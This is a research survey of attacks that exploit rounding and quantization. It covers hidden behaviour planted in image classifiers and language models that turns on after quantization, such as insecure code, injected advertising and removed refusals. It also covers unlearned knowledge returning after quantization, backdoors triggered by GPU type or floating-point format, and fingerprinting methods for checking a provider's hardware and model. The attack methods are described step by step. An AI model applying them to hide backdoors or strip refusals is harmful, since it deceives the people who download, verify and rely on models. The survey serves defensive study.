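A weight of 5.3 is safe in both versions and 6.2 is harmful in both, but 5.8 is safe as published and becomes harmful when rounded to 6. No single weight determines whether a real model refuses a request, but every quantized weight has a range of original values that round to it, and small shifts within those ranges add up across billions of weights.

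An attacker starts with a model trained to misbehave and calculates, for each weight, the interval of values that round to the same quantized value. The attacker then trains the full-precision model to behave well, moving any weight that leaves its interval back inside it. This is projected gradient descent (PGD) applied to weights instead of pixels. When a user quantizes the model, rounding erases the retraining and the bad behaviour returns.

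### Image classifiers

In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) used a simpler method without intervals. They trained image classifiers both to answer correctly at full precision and to show the attacker's chosen behaviour after quantization. One altered ResNet18 was 93.2% accurate on CIFAR-10 at 32 bits but 10.0% accurate, no better than guessing, at every width from eight bits to four. An unaltered ResNet18 lost no accuracy at eight bits.

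They could also limit the damage to one class of pictures. Accuracy on that class fell from 98.9% to zero at eight bits, while it stayed at 92.4% on the other classes. In a third attack, quantization activated a backdoor that responded to a white square in the corner of the picture. The square produced the attacker's label 11.3% of the time at 32 bits and 99.2% at eight. Careless or random changes to a model don't have such effects. When the team added random noise to the weights of 40 ordinary networks, quantization lowered their accuracy by 13% at most.

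Hong and colleagues then tried to remove the planted behaviour. Adding noise about as large as the rounding error left the backdoor working. The noise restored accuracy to 92% in the 8-bit version of the network whose overall accuracy had been attacked, but the 4-bit version remained at 13%. Retraining the whole network on a small part of the original data removed both attacks, but retraining only the last layer, a common shortcut when adapting a network to a new task, did not. A network adapted this way was only 20–24% accurate after quantization, compared with 71% for one adapted from a clean network.

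### Language models that look safe until someone quantizes them

In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues applied the interval attack to language models. They targeted the 8-bit format LLM.int8() and the 4-bit formats NF4 and FP4, all of which users can apply at home with a single setting. They computed each weight's interval for all three formats and kept the weight within the overlap, so one published model misbehaved in whichever of these formats the user picked.

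| Model | What the team measured | Original model (%) | Attacked, full precision (%) | Attacked, quantized (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3b | Code without security flaws | 70.5 | 82.6 | 2.8–7.2 |
| Phi-2 | Code without security flaws | 78.2 | 98.0 | 17.9–22.2 |
| Gemma-2b | Refusals of harmless requests | 0.2 | 0.7 | 25.9–39.1 |
| Gemma-2b | Answers that mention McDonald's | 0 | 0.1 | 65.9–74.7 |
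| Phi-3-mini | Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1 | 0.3 | 46.7–72.3 |

In a test for four kinds of flaw in Python code, the attacked coding models in the table wrote safer code at full precision than the originals did. A user who compared them on a public leaderboard might therefore prefer an attacked model. Phi-3-mini's safety training did not protect it from the attack.

Models with larger weights are easier to attack because they have larger quantization steps and wider intervals. The average interval was 0.00075 wide in Phi-2 and 0.00044 in the smaller StarCoder-1b. The gap in secure code between the full-precision and quantized versions reached 80 points in Phi-2 and 56 in StarCoder-1b.

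These widths also help explain when noise works as a defence. Egashira and colleagues added random noise to Phi-2's weights before quantizing them to eight bits. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 rarely pushes a weight out of its interval, and only 32.6% of the model's code was secure. At 0.001, most weights end up in a different interval, and 97.5% of the code was secure, with almost no loss on standard benchmarks. At 0.01, the noise is nearly half as large as an average weight, and the model's full-precision score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 48.7% to 9.8%. The team warned that noise might have side effects that benchmarks don't measure.

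### Conversion by an honest third party

Many people who run models on their own computers download them already quantized, in the GGUF format used by llama.cpp and Ollama. GGUF's popular "k-quant" types range from two to six bits per weight. For each small block of weights, the software tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest total error. Changing one weight can therefore change how its neighbours round, so an attacker can't compute the exact range within which each weight can change and still round to the same value.

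Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap* that approximate intervals are good enough. Their method lets most weights move only towards their quantized values. For example, a weight of 0.1234 that rounds to 0.125 could move anywhere between those two numbers. This move reduces the rounding error, so the software usually still rounds the weight to 0.125.

The more complex rounding of k-quant types did not prevent the attack. On Llama 3.1 8B in the common 4-bit type Q4_K_M, the share of secure code fell from 99.9% at full precision to 20.0% after quantization. In a separate attack, the share of answers mentioning McDonald's rose from 0.6% to 86.9%. A single altered model could also target nine k-quant types at once, and between 11% and 44% of its code was then secure, depending on the type.

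A volunteer with no bad intentions may convert the file. The attacker publishes a full-precision model that passes its tests, the volunteer uploads GGUF versions for other people's convenience, and the harmful behaviour first appears in those versions, which the attacker never touched. More than 70,000 k-quant models were on Hugging Face when the study appeared.

Noise helped here too, but the right amount depended on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, a noise level of 0.0001 was enough and 0.001 reduced the model's abilities, while Qwen2.5-3B needed 0.001. A user who doesn't know whether a model contains an attack has no simple way to choose the amount.

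### Refusals that disappear after quantization

Dong and colleagues used the same principle to remove refusals. They trained three chat models to answer harmful requests, then trained the full-precision versions to refuse again. The first three rows below show their results on AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. The other rows come from a similar experiment in *Mind the Gap*.

| Model | Format | Original model: harmful answers (%) | Attacked, full precision (%) | Attacked, quantized (%) |
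|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Chat-1.8B | INT8 | 7 | 3 | 94 |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | INT8 | 5 | 6 | 95 |
| Llama 2 7B | INT8 | 0 | 1 | 95 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q4_K_M | 20.0 | 4.3 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Q4_K_M | 10.3 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Q4_K_M | 6.0 | 8.0 | 93.7 |

PrisonBreak's bit-flip jailbreak had similar success rates, but the attacker needed access to the victim's GPU. Here the attacker only has to publish a model and wait for someone to quantize it.

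Users often train a downloaded model further, which can move weights out of the intervals. To make the attack last, Dong and colleagues concentrated the hidden change in weights that affect refusals but barely change during ordinary training. After two of their models were trained further on public instruction datasets, between 41% and 65% of harmful requests still succeeded, compared with 13% to 29% under the 2024 method. More training weakened both attacks, and after five passes through one dataset, their attack succeeded on 11% of requests. Adding a prompt with safety instructions and worked examples had no effect, and the quantized models still answered at least 95% of harmful requests.

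### Attacks and defences in 2026

Noise works by moving weights out of their intervals, so it may fail against an attack that doesn't depend on those intervals. *Widening the Gap* (2026) introduced such an attack. It uses outliers, unusually large weights that can cause smaller weights in their group to round to zero. An attacker can therefore insert outliers into chosen groups to make quantization wipe out specific parts of the model. The attack also works on AWQ and GPTQ, two widely used 4-bit methods that earlier attacks had failed to compromise consistently. Both methods use sample text to keep the quantized model's outputs close to the original's.

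Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, compared several defences against both kinds of attack and proposed a new one. Their method runs the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts and gives each layer's input to the full-precision version of that layer as well. It then finds the directions in which the two outputs differ most and corrects the quantized layer along them:

corrected output = Q(z) + (F(z) − Q(z)) × P

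Q(z) and F(z) are the outputs of the quantized and full-precision layers for the input z, and P keeps only the chosen directions. The correction for each layer fits into two small tables of numbers, so the user doesn't have to keep the full-precision model.

| Defence | Jailbreak hidden in intervals, Llama 3.2 3B (%) | Outlier attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1 | 68.2 |
| Noise of 0.001 | 0.0 | 58.7 |
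| QVec (counteracts the shift in weights caused by quantization) | 0.0 | 65.6 |
| QuantGuard (chooses which weights to round up or down) | 0.0 | 69.4 |
| ReQOR, 32 directions per layer | 3.3 | 6.9 |
| ReQOR, all directions found | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The figures are attack success rates, averaged over INT8, NF4 and FP4 for the interval attack and over eight combinations of model, behaviour and format for the outlier attack. Noise stopped the interval attack on this model as well as ReQOR did, but it barely affected the outlier attack. QuantGuard chooses among the available rounded values, which doesn't help when an outlier has spread those values too far apart.

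ReQOR's strongest version raised the average size of four quantized models from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB. The originals took 9.74 GiB in FP32, so they would take about 4.87 GiB in a 16-bit format, and a user could run them that way without any repair. The version with 32 directions is more practical, at 2.90 GiB.

Seo and colleagues did not test an attack designed for their defence. They note that an attacker might make the quantized and full-precision layers differ very little on harmless prompts, so that the repair misses the directions that matter. Adaptive attacks of this kind broke most of the image-classifier defences described earlier.

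Attackers may not need to supply the whole model. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker supplies only an adapter, a small file of extra weights that users add to a model they already trust. The hidden behaviour appears when the user quantizes the trusted model, and the attacker doesn't have to know which quantization settings the user will choose. *AGENTQ* (2026) extends quantization-activated attacks to agents, which are language models that act by calling other software.

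### When ordinary quantization weakens refusals

The evidence on untampered models is mixed. Dong and colleagues' unaltered models gave harmful answers to 7%, 5% and 0% of requests both before and after INT8 quantization. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* cites a systematic study which found that 4-bit quantization largely preserves trustworthiness, although good scores on ordinary tasks can hide the remaining risks.

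Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found much larger changes with some methods. The study compared GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In 7 of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 12 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same or improved.

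| Model | Change in refusals, AWQ / GPTQ (points) | Change in answer quality, AWQ / GPTQ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −61.8 / −68.2 | +8.3 / +8.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −22.7 / −20.9 | −0.8 / 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | −15.9 / −12.3 | −1.5 / −0.3 |
| Phi-2 | not listed / −55.5 | not listed / +3.2 |

The GGUF versions did much better than the AWQ and GPTQ versions. From Q4_K_M upwards, the refusal rate measured by an AI judge changed by less than 3 points in every model. At Q2_K, with about two bits per weight, it changed by up to 16 points. AWQ and GPTQ also used four bits here, so the number of bits can't explain the difference between the methods. This may be because AWQ and GPTQ rely on sample text. If the sample contains few harmful requests, these methods would do little to preserve the model's response to them.

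Kadadekar looked inside the models for a cause but found no clear one. The direction in the activations that researchers associate with refusal had hardly moved, even in models that had stopped refusing. Neurons linked to safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was true whether or not a model had lost its refusals. The gain of more than 8 points in answer quality for Llama 3.2 1B is odd, because rounding rarely improves a model this much. The versions may have differed in something other than the rounding, such as the software or how it presented the prompts.

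Some of the losses that researchers attribute to quantization probably come from the training that accompanies it. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four quantization methods on Llama 2 7B, which gave harmful answers to 0.3% of requests before quantization. Three of the methods train the model on example conversations.

| Harmful answers from Llama 2 7B (%) | INT8 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|
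| LLM-QAT, harmless examples | 15.1 | 16.9 |
| AQLM, harmless examples | 17.1 | 18.5 |
| QLoRA, harmless examples | 41.7 | 42.3 |
| LLM-QAT, openly harmful examples | 65.4 | 71.2 |
| AQLM, openly harmful examples | 75.3 | 77.4 |
| QLoRA, openly harmful examples | 83.2 | 85.3 |

With harmless examples, INT8 and INT4 differed by less than 2 points, even though INT8's steps are about 18 times finer. This suggests that rounding was not the main cause of the damage. The choice of examples mattered much more, although each set contained only ten. A company that lets a contractor quantize its model therefore has to check the contractor's examples as well as the number format.

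AWQ, the fourth method, involves no such training. Chen and colleagues tested it with settings that make the model choose less probable words more often, which is itself a simple form of jailbreak. Under these settings, the share of harmful answers from Llama 2 7B rose from 29.8% before quantization to 39.1% in INT8 and 42.4% in INT4. AWQ appears to weaken refusals without further training, but the effect is much smaller than it looks when the results are compared with 0.3%.

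The same team proposed a repair called Q-resafe to restore refusals. It trains the quantized model to prefer the original model's answers to a set of requests, which serve as examples of safe behaviour. The training changes only the weights that matter most for safety, which leaves the model's other abilities mostly intact. The team reported that repaired models were about as safe as the originals. The repair requires a safe original model and must be repeated for each quantized version.

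### Unlearned knowledge that returns

Developers sometimes try to make a model forget part of its training data, such as private information or copyrighted text. Retraining from scratch without the data would cost too much, so they adjust the finished model instead, a process called unlearning. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that quantization can undo unlearning.

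Researchers tested six unlearning methods on models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With the methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after 4-bit quantization. For one method tested on the novels, the figure rose from 13% to 89%.

The proposed explanation is the same rounding that quantization attacks exploit. Developers change the weights very little during unlearning to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Common unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, while Llama 3 8B was originally trained with a peak rate of 0.0003. The learning rate controls how much each training update changes the weights. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.1234 to 0.1214. With the INT4 step of 0.0907, both values round to 0.0907, and the change disappears.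 With the INT8 step of 0.005, the old value rounds to 0.125 and the new one to 0.120, so an 8-bit version should preserve more of the unlearning.

A larger change to the weights would survive rounding but do more damage to the model's other abilities. In an earlier benchmark that Zhang and colleagues cite, one unlearning method reduced the model's general performance by 18% with a safeguard for other abilities and by nearly 100% without one. They suggested larger training steps, limited to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. This reduced how much of that knowledge returned after rounding, but the results depended heavily on the settings.

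The same could happen when a developer fixes a dangerous behaviour with a small amount of extra training and then publishes the weights. A user who converts the model to four bits may unknowingly bring the behaviour back.

### Testing the version that people use

A safety test applies to the number format in which the tester ran the model. Egashira and colleagues recommend that users test the quantized version before relying on it, and that sites such as Hugging Face check how uploaded models behave after quantization. These tests would catch most of the changes described above, but a popular model can exist in dozens of versions, and each test covers only certain behaviours. Someone who checks a quantized coding assistant for harmful answers could miss that it has started to write insecure code. Even a test in the right format may miss a backdoor, because backdoors can also respond to the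 type of chip.

A quick first check could show which versions need full testing. Kadadekar noticed that when models refused less often, their remaining refusals became longer and opened with a wider range of phrases. A score based on these changes flagged all ten versions in which refusals had fallen sharply while quality held up reasonably well, and it rated 23 of the 45 quantized versions as low risk. The score was tuned on these same versions, so it would need recalibrating before use on other models or software.

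A developer can avoid one conversion by training a model for a 4-bit format and publishing it only in that format. The developer then tests the same weights that users download, and an attacker has no extra digits in which to hide a change. Software that expands the weights to 16 bits for the arithmetic changes them little or not at all. An attacker could still plant an ordinary backdoor, but it would be active in the published version, so a test might find it.

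The problem returns if users convert the model again. FP4 and INT4 space their values differently, so converting between them rounds the weights again, though an attacker would have much less freedom because each published weight could take only a few values. Further training is a greater concern. If a user expands the weights to 16 bits, trains the model to refuse a new kind of request and rounds the result back to four bits, the rounding may erase part of the training, as it did with unlearning. ReQOR and Q-resafe might not help with a model published only in four bits, because both need a higher-precision version for comparison.

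## Rounding differences between chips, from 2021

Two platforms can give slightly different results even with the same weights and number format, because they round differently. These differences rarely change a model's answer by chance. Since 2021, researchers have shown that an attacker can exploit them to change the answer, and that a customer can use them to check which chip and model a provider is running.

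### Networks proved to be robust

A failed attack on a classifier doesn't prove that the classifier is robust. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no successful attack exists. Given a picture and a limit ε on how much each pixel may change, it looks for the allowed change with the smallest margin:

margin = score of the correct label − highest score of any other label

If even the smallest margin is above zero, no allowed change can alter the label.

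The proof usually describes an ideal network that computes with exact numbers, while the real network rounds. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this gap to find adversarial pictures that a verifier called MIPVerify had ruled out. They presented the work at a conference in 2021. Their method has three steps:

1. Darken a picture until MIPVerify can only just prove that the network is robust for it. Changing the brightness by another ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
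2. Use MIPVerify to find the allowed change with the smallest margin, which is now almost zero.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 to small patches of the resulting picture, and keep those that reduce the margin, until rounding errors push it below zero.

MIPVerify was slow, so the researchers tested only 32 pictures each from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. They ran the networks with five implementations of convolution, two for ordinary processors and three for GPUs. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, and at least once on every implementation. It succeeded in half of the 64 cases on a GPU implementation that used the Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but less exact.

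These pictures were artificial, since the attack had darkened them to the limit of what MIPVerify could prove. A picture well within that limit would have kept its label. But a proof is meant to cover every picture an attacker might choose, including artificial ones.

Nobody has shown that proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999 always leaves enough room for rounding errors, so Jia and Rinard reject that fix. They see more promise in quantization. If all weights and activations are multiples of fixed steps, every exact result is also a multiple of a known step. As long as rounding errors stay below half that step, the software can round each result back to the exact value, and every platform gets the same result. Binarized networks are the extreme case of quantization, and verifiers that give exact proofs for them already exist.

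### Where the differences come from

In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) ran the same image classifiers on 75 platforms, 64 with ordinary processors and 11 with GPUs. Given the same model and picture, the platforms produced up to 26 different lists of label probabilities.

On ordinary processors, the differences came mainly from instructions that handle several numbers at once. A processor that adds sixteen FP32 numbers at a time groups a long sum differently from one that adds eight. With more cores, each core may not have enough numbers to fill the wide instructions, so some differences disappear. Nine processor families gave five different results with two cores each, but only three with sixteen.

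On GPUs, the differences came mainly from the choice of algorithm. The software can compute a convolution in several ways, and just before the first run it times each of them once and picks the fastest. A short delay elsewhere in the computer can change which one it picks. In 33 runs of the same model and picture on one P100 GPU, the software used six sequences of algorithms and produced four different results.

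Such differences almost never changed the label of an ordinary picture. In an example from Schlögl and colleagues, two Intel processors gave the label "Shirt" a probability of 0.98742348, and an AMD processor gave it 0.98742346. The researchers then searched for a picture on the boundary between two labels. The Intel processors labelled that picture "Shirt" with a probability of 0.50000011, while the AMD processor labelled it "Coat" with 0.49999996.

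Möller and others later made similar pictures that a model labels differently depending on which mathematical software library it uses. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of them work, describes an image that could be labelled "cat" with Intel's library and "dog" with NVIDIA's. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes the same point about medical images. A rounding difference matters when it changes which answer leads, which doesn't happen when the leading answer is well ahead.

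### Networks that respond to their platform

Jia and Rinard mostly attacked honest networks. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built dishonest ones, with a hidden switch that depends on the platform's arithmetic. The simplest switch is a single neuron that computes

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

The exact answer is 1. In FP32, neighbouring values just above 2²⁴ are 2 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing and the neuron returns 0. In the 64-bit format FP64, it returns 1. The rest of the network can use this output to turn harmful behaviour on or off.

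They added such a switch to a classifier for handwritten digits. One version was 98.11% accurate in FP64 and 0.11% accurate in FP32. Reversing the switch swapped the two figures. The platform triggered the switch, so the picture needed no special mark.

Another switch detects the order of addition by summing 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴. If the chip adds from left to right, the ones reach 512 before 2²⁴ is added. That total is too large to be rounded away, so the answer is 512. If the chip starts with 2²⁴, it rounds away each 1 it adds, and the answer is 0. A related switch responded to the batch size. With the same software on the same GPU, the network containing it was 0.11% accurate when it processed one picture at a time and 98.11% accurate with ten.

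The team then ran eight well-known verifiers, some in several configurations. All eight missed the switch for precision and the switch with 512 ones. They all detected the switch that responded to batch size, because its harmful output fell within the range they calculate for ordinary left-to-right addition. The switch for precision worked in practice, but the switch with 512 ones did not activate on any of the eight platforms tested, so the verifiers' missing it shows a gap in the proofs more than a working attack.

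A verifier can give a valid guarantee if it follows the exact order of addition. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover every possible order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst one is computationally intractable in general. Slides from Continental (2026), a car-parts company that works with the group, report a new verifier that handles different orders and covers these backdoors. The group was still preparing a paper on it in February 2026.

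### Backdoors triggered by the type of GPU

The switches above rely on conspicuous weights such as 2²⁴, but Möller and colleagues did not need them. They moved the boundary between two labels so close to a chosen picture that ordinary rounding determines which label it gets. The altered model labels that picture correctly on one GPU and wrongly on another, while its output for other pictures is almost unchanged.

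The attack alternates between two steps. In the first, the attacker trains the model on one GPU to bring the two highest scores for the chosen picture together:

loss = α × (highest score − second-highest score) + β × (lead of any wrong label over the correct one) + γ × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The second term discourages the model from scoring a wrong label highest on this GPU. The third keeps the weights θ close to the original weights θ₀, so that the model's other answers barely change. After 500 updates the picture lies almost on the boundary, but different GPUs will usually still give it the same label.

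Rounding differences have no usable gradient, so training can't make the two GPUs disagree. In the second step, the attacker therefore makes 256 slightly different copies of the model and tries them on both GPUs. Some copies have their weights in a different order, which changes nothing in exact arithmetic but alters the rounding. Others have five flipped bits. The attacker discards any copy that keeps less than 95% of the original performance, and stops when one gives different labels on the two GPUs. Six rounds of both steps were enough.

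Möller and colleagues tested three image classifiers trained on ImageNet: ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a Vision Transformer (ViT). They used five NVIDIA GPU configurations and attacked 100 randomly chosen pictures for each pair. One configuration was an A100 with MIG, a feature that divides a GPU into several virtual ones.

| Average attack success in FP32 (%) | ViT | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
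|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| A100 | 98 | 75 | 100 |
| A100 with MIG | 98 | 75 | 100 |
| A40 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Quadro RTX 6000 | 94 | 100 | 100 |

Each figure averages that GPU's pairings with the other four. The 75% for ResNet-18 arises because the A100 gave identical results with and without MIG, so the attack had no difference to exploit and failed on that pair. It succeeded on all the others. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. These results are for FP32, the most precise of the three formats in the study, although switching to a more precise format is a common suggestion against rounding problems.

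The attacker can also target one GPU type while the model stays correct on the others. This worked for at least 90% of the pictures on ResNet-18 and EfficientNetV2-S, and for 64% to 93% on the ViT. A customer who tests a model on a small development GPU would then see nothing wrong.

Each of these backdoors affects only one picture, which the attacker chose in advance, whereas backdoors activated by quantization can change a model's general behaviour. The attack's success rate stayed above 50% with up to four pictures in the same model, but the attack became ineffective with more.

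Möller and colleagues tried four countermeasures. Adding random noise to the input had little effect up to about 1,000 times the smallest step of the number format, but larger noise quickly disabled the backdoors. For a value near 1 in FP32, 1,000 steps are only about 0.0001, much less than one level of pixel brightness, so this defence may reduce accuracy only slightly. Changing the batch size was unreliable. Depending on the model and the GPUs, it left nearly all, about half, a fifth or almost none of the backdoors working.

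The other two countermeasures were to run the FP32 model in mixed precision, which does part of the arithmetic in a smaller format, and to fine-tune it by training it a little further on clean pictures.

| Backdoors that still worked (%) | ViT | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed precision | about 25 | about 10 | about 20 |
| One step of fine-tuning | 5.98 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Three steps of fine-tuning | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

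Fine-tuning works so well because the attack depends on an extremely small margin, and almost any change to the weights moves the boundary by more than that. An attacker who expected fine-tuning might look for a backdoor that survives it, as Dong and colleagues did for quantization. This would probably be much harder here, because the attacker would have to predict the new boundary to within a rounding error.

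Möller and colleagues did not test a language model. Language models often reach near-ties between two tokens without any attack, as in the earlier example where "know" and "have" were almost equally probable. An attacker might try to create such a tie between refusing a request and answering it, but the success rates for image classifiers don't show how well that would work.

### Identifying a platform from its outputs

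The same differences can help a customer who rents access to a model find out what it runs on. A provider might promise an H100 but use a cheaper GPU, perhaps one without the security features in the contract. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways to check.

One method uses pictures on the boundary between two labels, like the "Shirt" and "Coat" example. The tester prepares pictures that get different labels on different platforms, sends them to the provider and compares the answers. This worked for image classifiers but was unstable for language models, because text consists of separate tokens, so the tester can't adjust it in tiny steps.

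The other method needs no specially prepared inputs. The tester asks a language model for random words and collects the scores or probabilities behind each token. Each platform leaves a slightly different pattern in the bits of these numbers, and the tester trains a simple classifier to tell the patterns apart. Training takes about 60,000 tokens from each candidate platform, which cost less than three dollars at typical prices.

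The classifier was accurate when the tester knew the model and could run it on the candidate platforms. The team ran Llama 3.1 8B on three GPU types, in FP16 and BF16, with three versions of the software for attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to each other. With 256 requests, the classifier picked the right one of these 18 combinations 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. All its mistakes were in FP16. In a test with commercial cloud GPUs and common server software, it picked the right one of 16 combinations 99.1% of the time.

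The method can't distinguish platforms that compute identically, such as the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti. It also needs separate training for each common batch size. When the tester did not know which language model was running, the classifier had to learn from other models. It then identified the number format correctly in 22.7% to 60.3% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing among the four formats.

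Many chatbots don't reveal their probabilities. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, showed that the text alone can be enough. They asked questions for which the model gives two answers nearly equal probability, such as whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The table shows the probabilities that Qwen2.5-7B gave on three platforms.

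| Server software | Attention software | GPU | "Yes" (%) | "No" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | FlashAttention | A100 | 37.75 | 62.24 |
| SGLang | FlashInfer | H100 | 49.99 | 49.99 |
| TensorRT-LLM | FlashInfer | H100 | 56.22 | 43.78 |

The number format probably explains these gaps, even though they look too large for rounding. A probability depends on the difference between scores, and the percentages in the table correspond to differences of almost exactly 0.5, 0 and 0.25 between the two answers. The models ran in BF16, where scores between 32 and 64 can only change in steps of 0.25. A tiny difference earlier in the calculation can therefore move a score by a whole step, which is enough to change a 50/50 split to 56/44.

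Wimbauer and colleagues also asked models to repeat a sentence 100 times, recall a rare string of characters and find a number in a long text. Each task exercises a different part of the software. They collected answers from 30 combinations of server software, attention software and GPU. When the model always chose the most probable token, their classifier identified all three components perfectly. This took as few as 113 prompts, though identifying a system can take several hundred.

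Most chatbots choose tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. This randomness hides some of the signal, so accuracy in identifying the GPU type fell to 78% at a temperature of 0.3 and 58% at 0.9, compared with 33% for guessing. The tester also has to know the model and its hidden instructions, and needs a copy of every candidate platform for training. These requirements rule out proprietary systems such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

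Attackers can also use the method to find out which server software a provider runs, then look up its known security flaws. A provider can limit the number of prompts per customer, although an attacker can open several accounts. The provider can also add noise to the model, but this changes some of its answers. Developers have also tried to use hardware fingerprints as keys that lock a model to approved chips.

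### Checking which model a provider ran

For most customers, the model matters more than the chip. A provider can save money by quantizing a model further than it admits, and it can also make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies that served the open model Kimi K2, some of which reached only 61–72% similarity to the reference version in how the model called other software. The paper also mentions a bug at Anthropic that for weeks prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen, so the model sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

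In principle, a provider could send a cryptographic proof that it ran the right calculation. One such system needs 803 seconds to prove one step of Llama 2 13B, so proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. Practical methods instead repeat the calculation on a trusted machine and compare the results. This is faster than generating the answer, because the checker already has the whole text and can process all its tokens at once.

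*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations from the model's last layer. For every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values and their positions and packs them into 258 bytes. The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. Small values often result from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which leaves mostly rounding error. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, the exponents matched in 99.5% of cases for the 128 largest values, compared with 91.5% for all 4,096 values.

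Ong and colleagues reported that TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision in their experiments without a false alarm, across several GPU types and software versions. Karvonen and colleagues, however, say that TOPLOC fails to detect small changes such as quantization because it uses one threshold for all models. The two teams may have tested different changes in precision.

Karvonen and colleagues also raise a more basic objection. A matching fingerprint shows that the model could produce these activations from the text, but not that it wrote the text. A dishonest provider could write an answer some other way, run the promised model over it and send a matching fingerprint.

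Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of each token. Many servers choose tokens by adding random noise to the scores and taking the highest total:

total = score + temperature × noise

If the provider and the checker start from the same random seed, they get the same noise and should nearly always choose the same token. When they don't, the checker measures how far apart the candidates were:

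divergence = checker's highest total − checker's total for the provider's token

At a temperature of 1, the checker calculates 12.00 + 0.40 = 12.40 for "know" and 11.90 + 0.45 = 12.35 for "have". If the provider chose "have", the divergence is 0.05, which rounding could easily explain. A token with a total of 9.20 would have a divergence of 3.20, which is much more suspicious.

The checker averages the divergence over many tokens, with a cap on extreme values, and compares it with results from honest machines. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method separated a model quantized to four bits from the original almost perfectly. The provider only has to use the agreed seed. If the model is openly available, a customer can run the check without the provider's cooperation by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the noise, and regenerating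 the answers on a trusted machine.

The team also developed Activation-DiFR, which compares compressed activations, as TOPLOC does. It needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization and sent 25–75% less data than earlier methods. Because it checks only activations, it can't show how the provider chose the tokens.

### The margin for honest disagreement

All of these methods must allow some disagreement, because an honest provider's chips may round differently from the checker's. TOPLOC's limits for BF16 let up to 38 of the 128 exponents (almost 30%) differ, although only 0.5% differed in the test above. Ong and colleagues set the limits with the honest cases that disagree most in mind. Tighter limits would catch more tampering but also wrongly flag more honest providers.

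The margin grows with the number of platforms that a checker accepts. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether Token-DiFR could detect a provider that used a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, detection was difficult when the honest results came from both A100 and H200 GPUs, because the two types gave results that differed too much. Detection was much better when the provider and checker used the same H200 setup.

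A deliberate error can do more harm than random rounding of the same size. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that when different operators each run part of a language model, tampering can go undetected by staying within the margin that checkers allow.

Random rounding can also cause real faults, so a checker that finds a mismatch can't assume that the provider cheated. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 reports of silent errors in the software that runs language models, which produce worse or inconsistent text without an error message. About 19.4% came purely from numerical precision, with no mistake in the program's logic.

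### Making a model's output repeatable

If honest machines always agreed exactly, a checker would need no margin, and a backdoor that depends on rounding would have no differences to trigger it. Language models are currently far from this level of agreement. Yuan and colleagues showed that the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the batch size can all change a model's answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in which a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion weights gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even though it always chose its most probable token.

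One remedy is to calculate in FP32, which removed the variation in Yuan and colleagues' test on competition mathematics. Storing the weights in FP32 doubles the memory they need, from 16 to 32 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. FP32 also makes rounding differences smaller without removing them, and Möller and colleagues' backdoors worked in FP32.

Another approach is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order however many other requests the GPU is handling. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab found that these remove much of the variation as long as the model, the software and the type of chip stay the same. A checker with the same setup can then regenerate an answer once and require an exact match.

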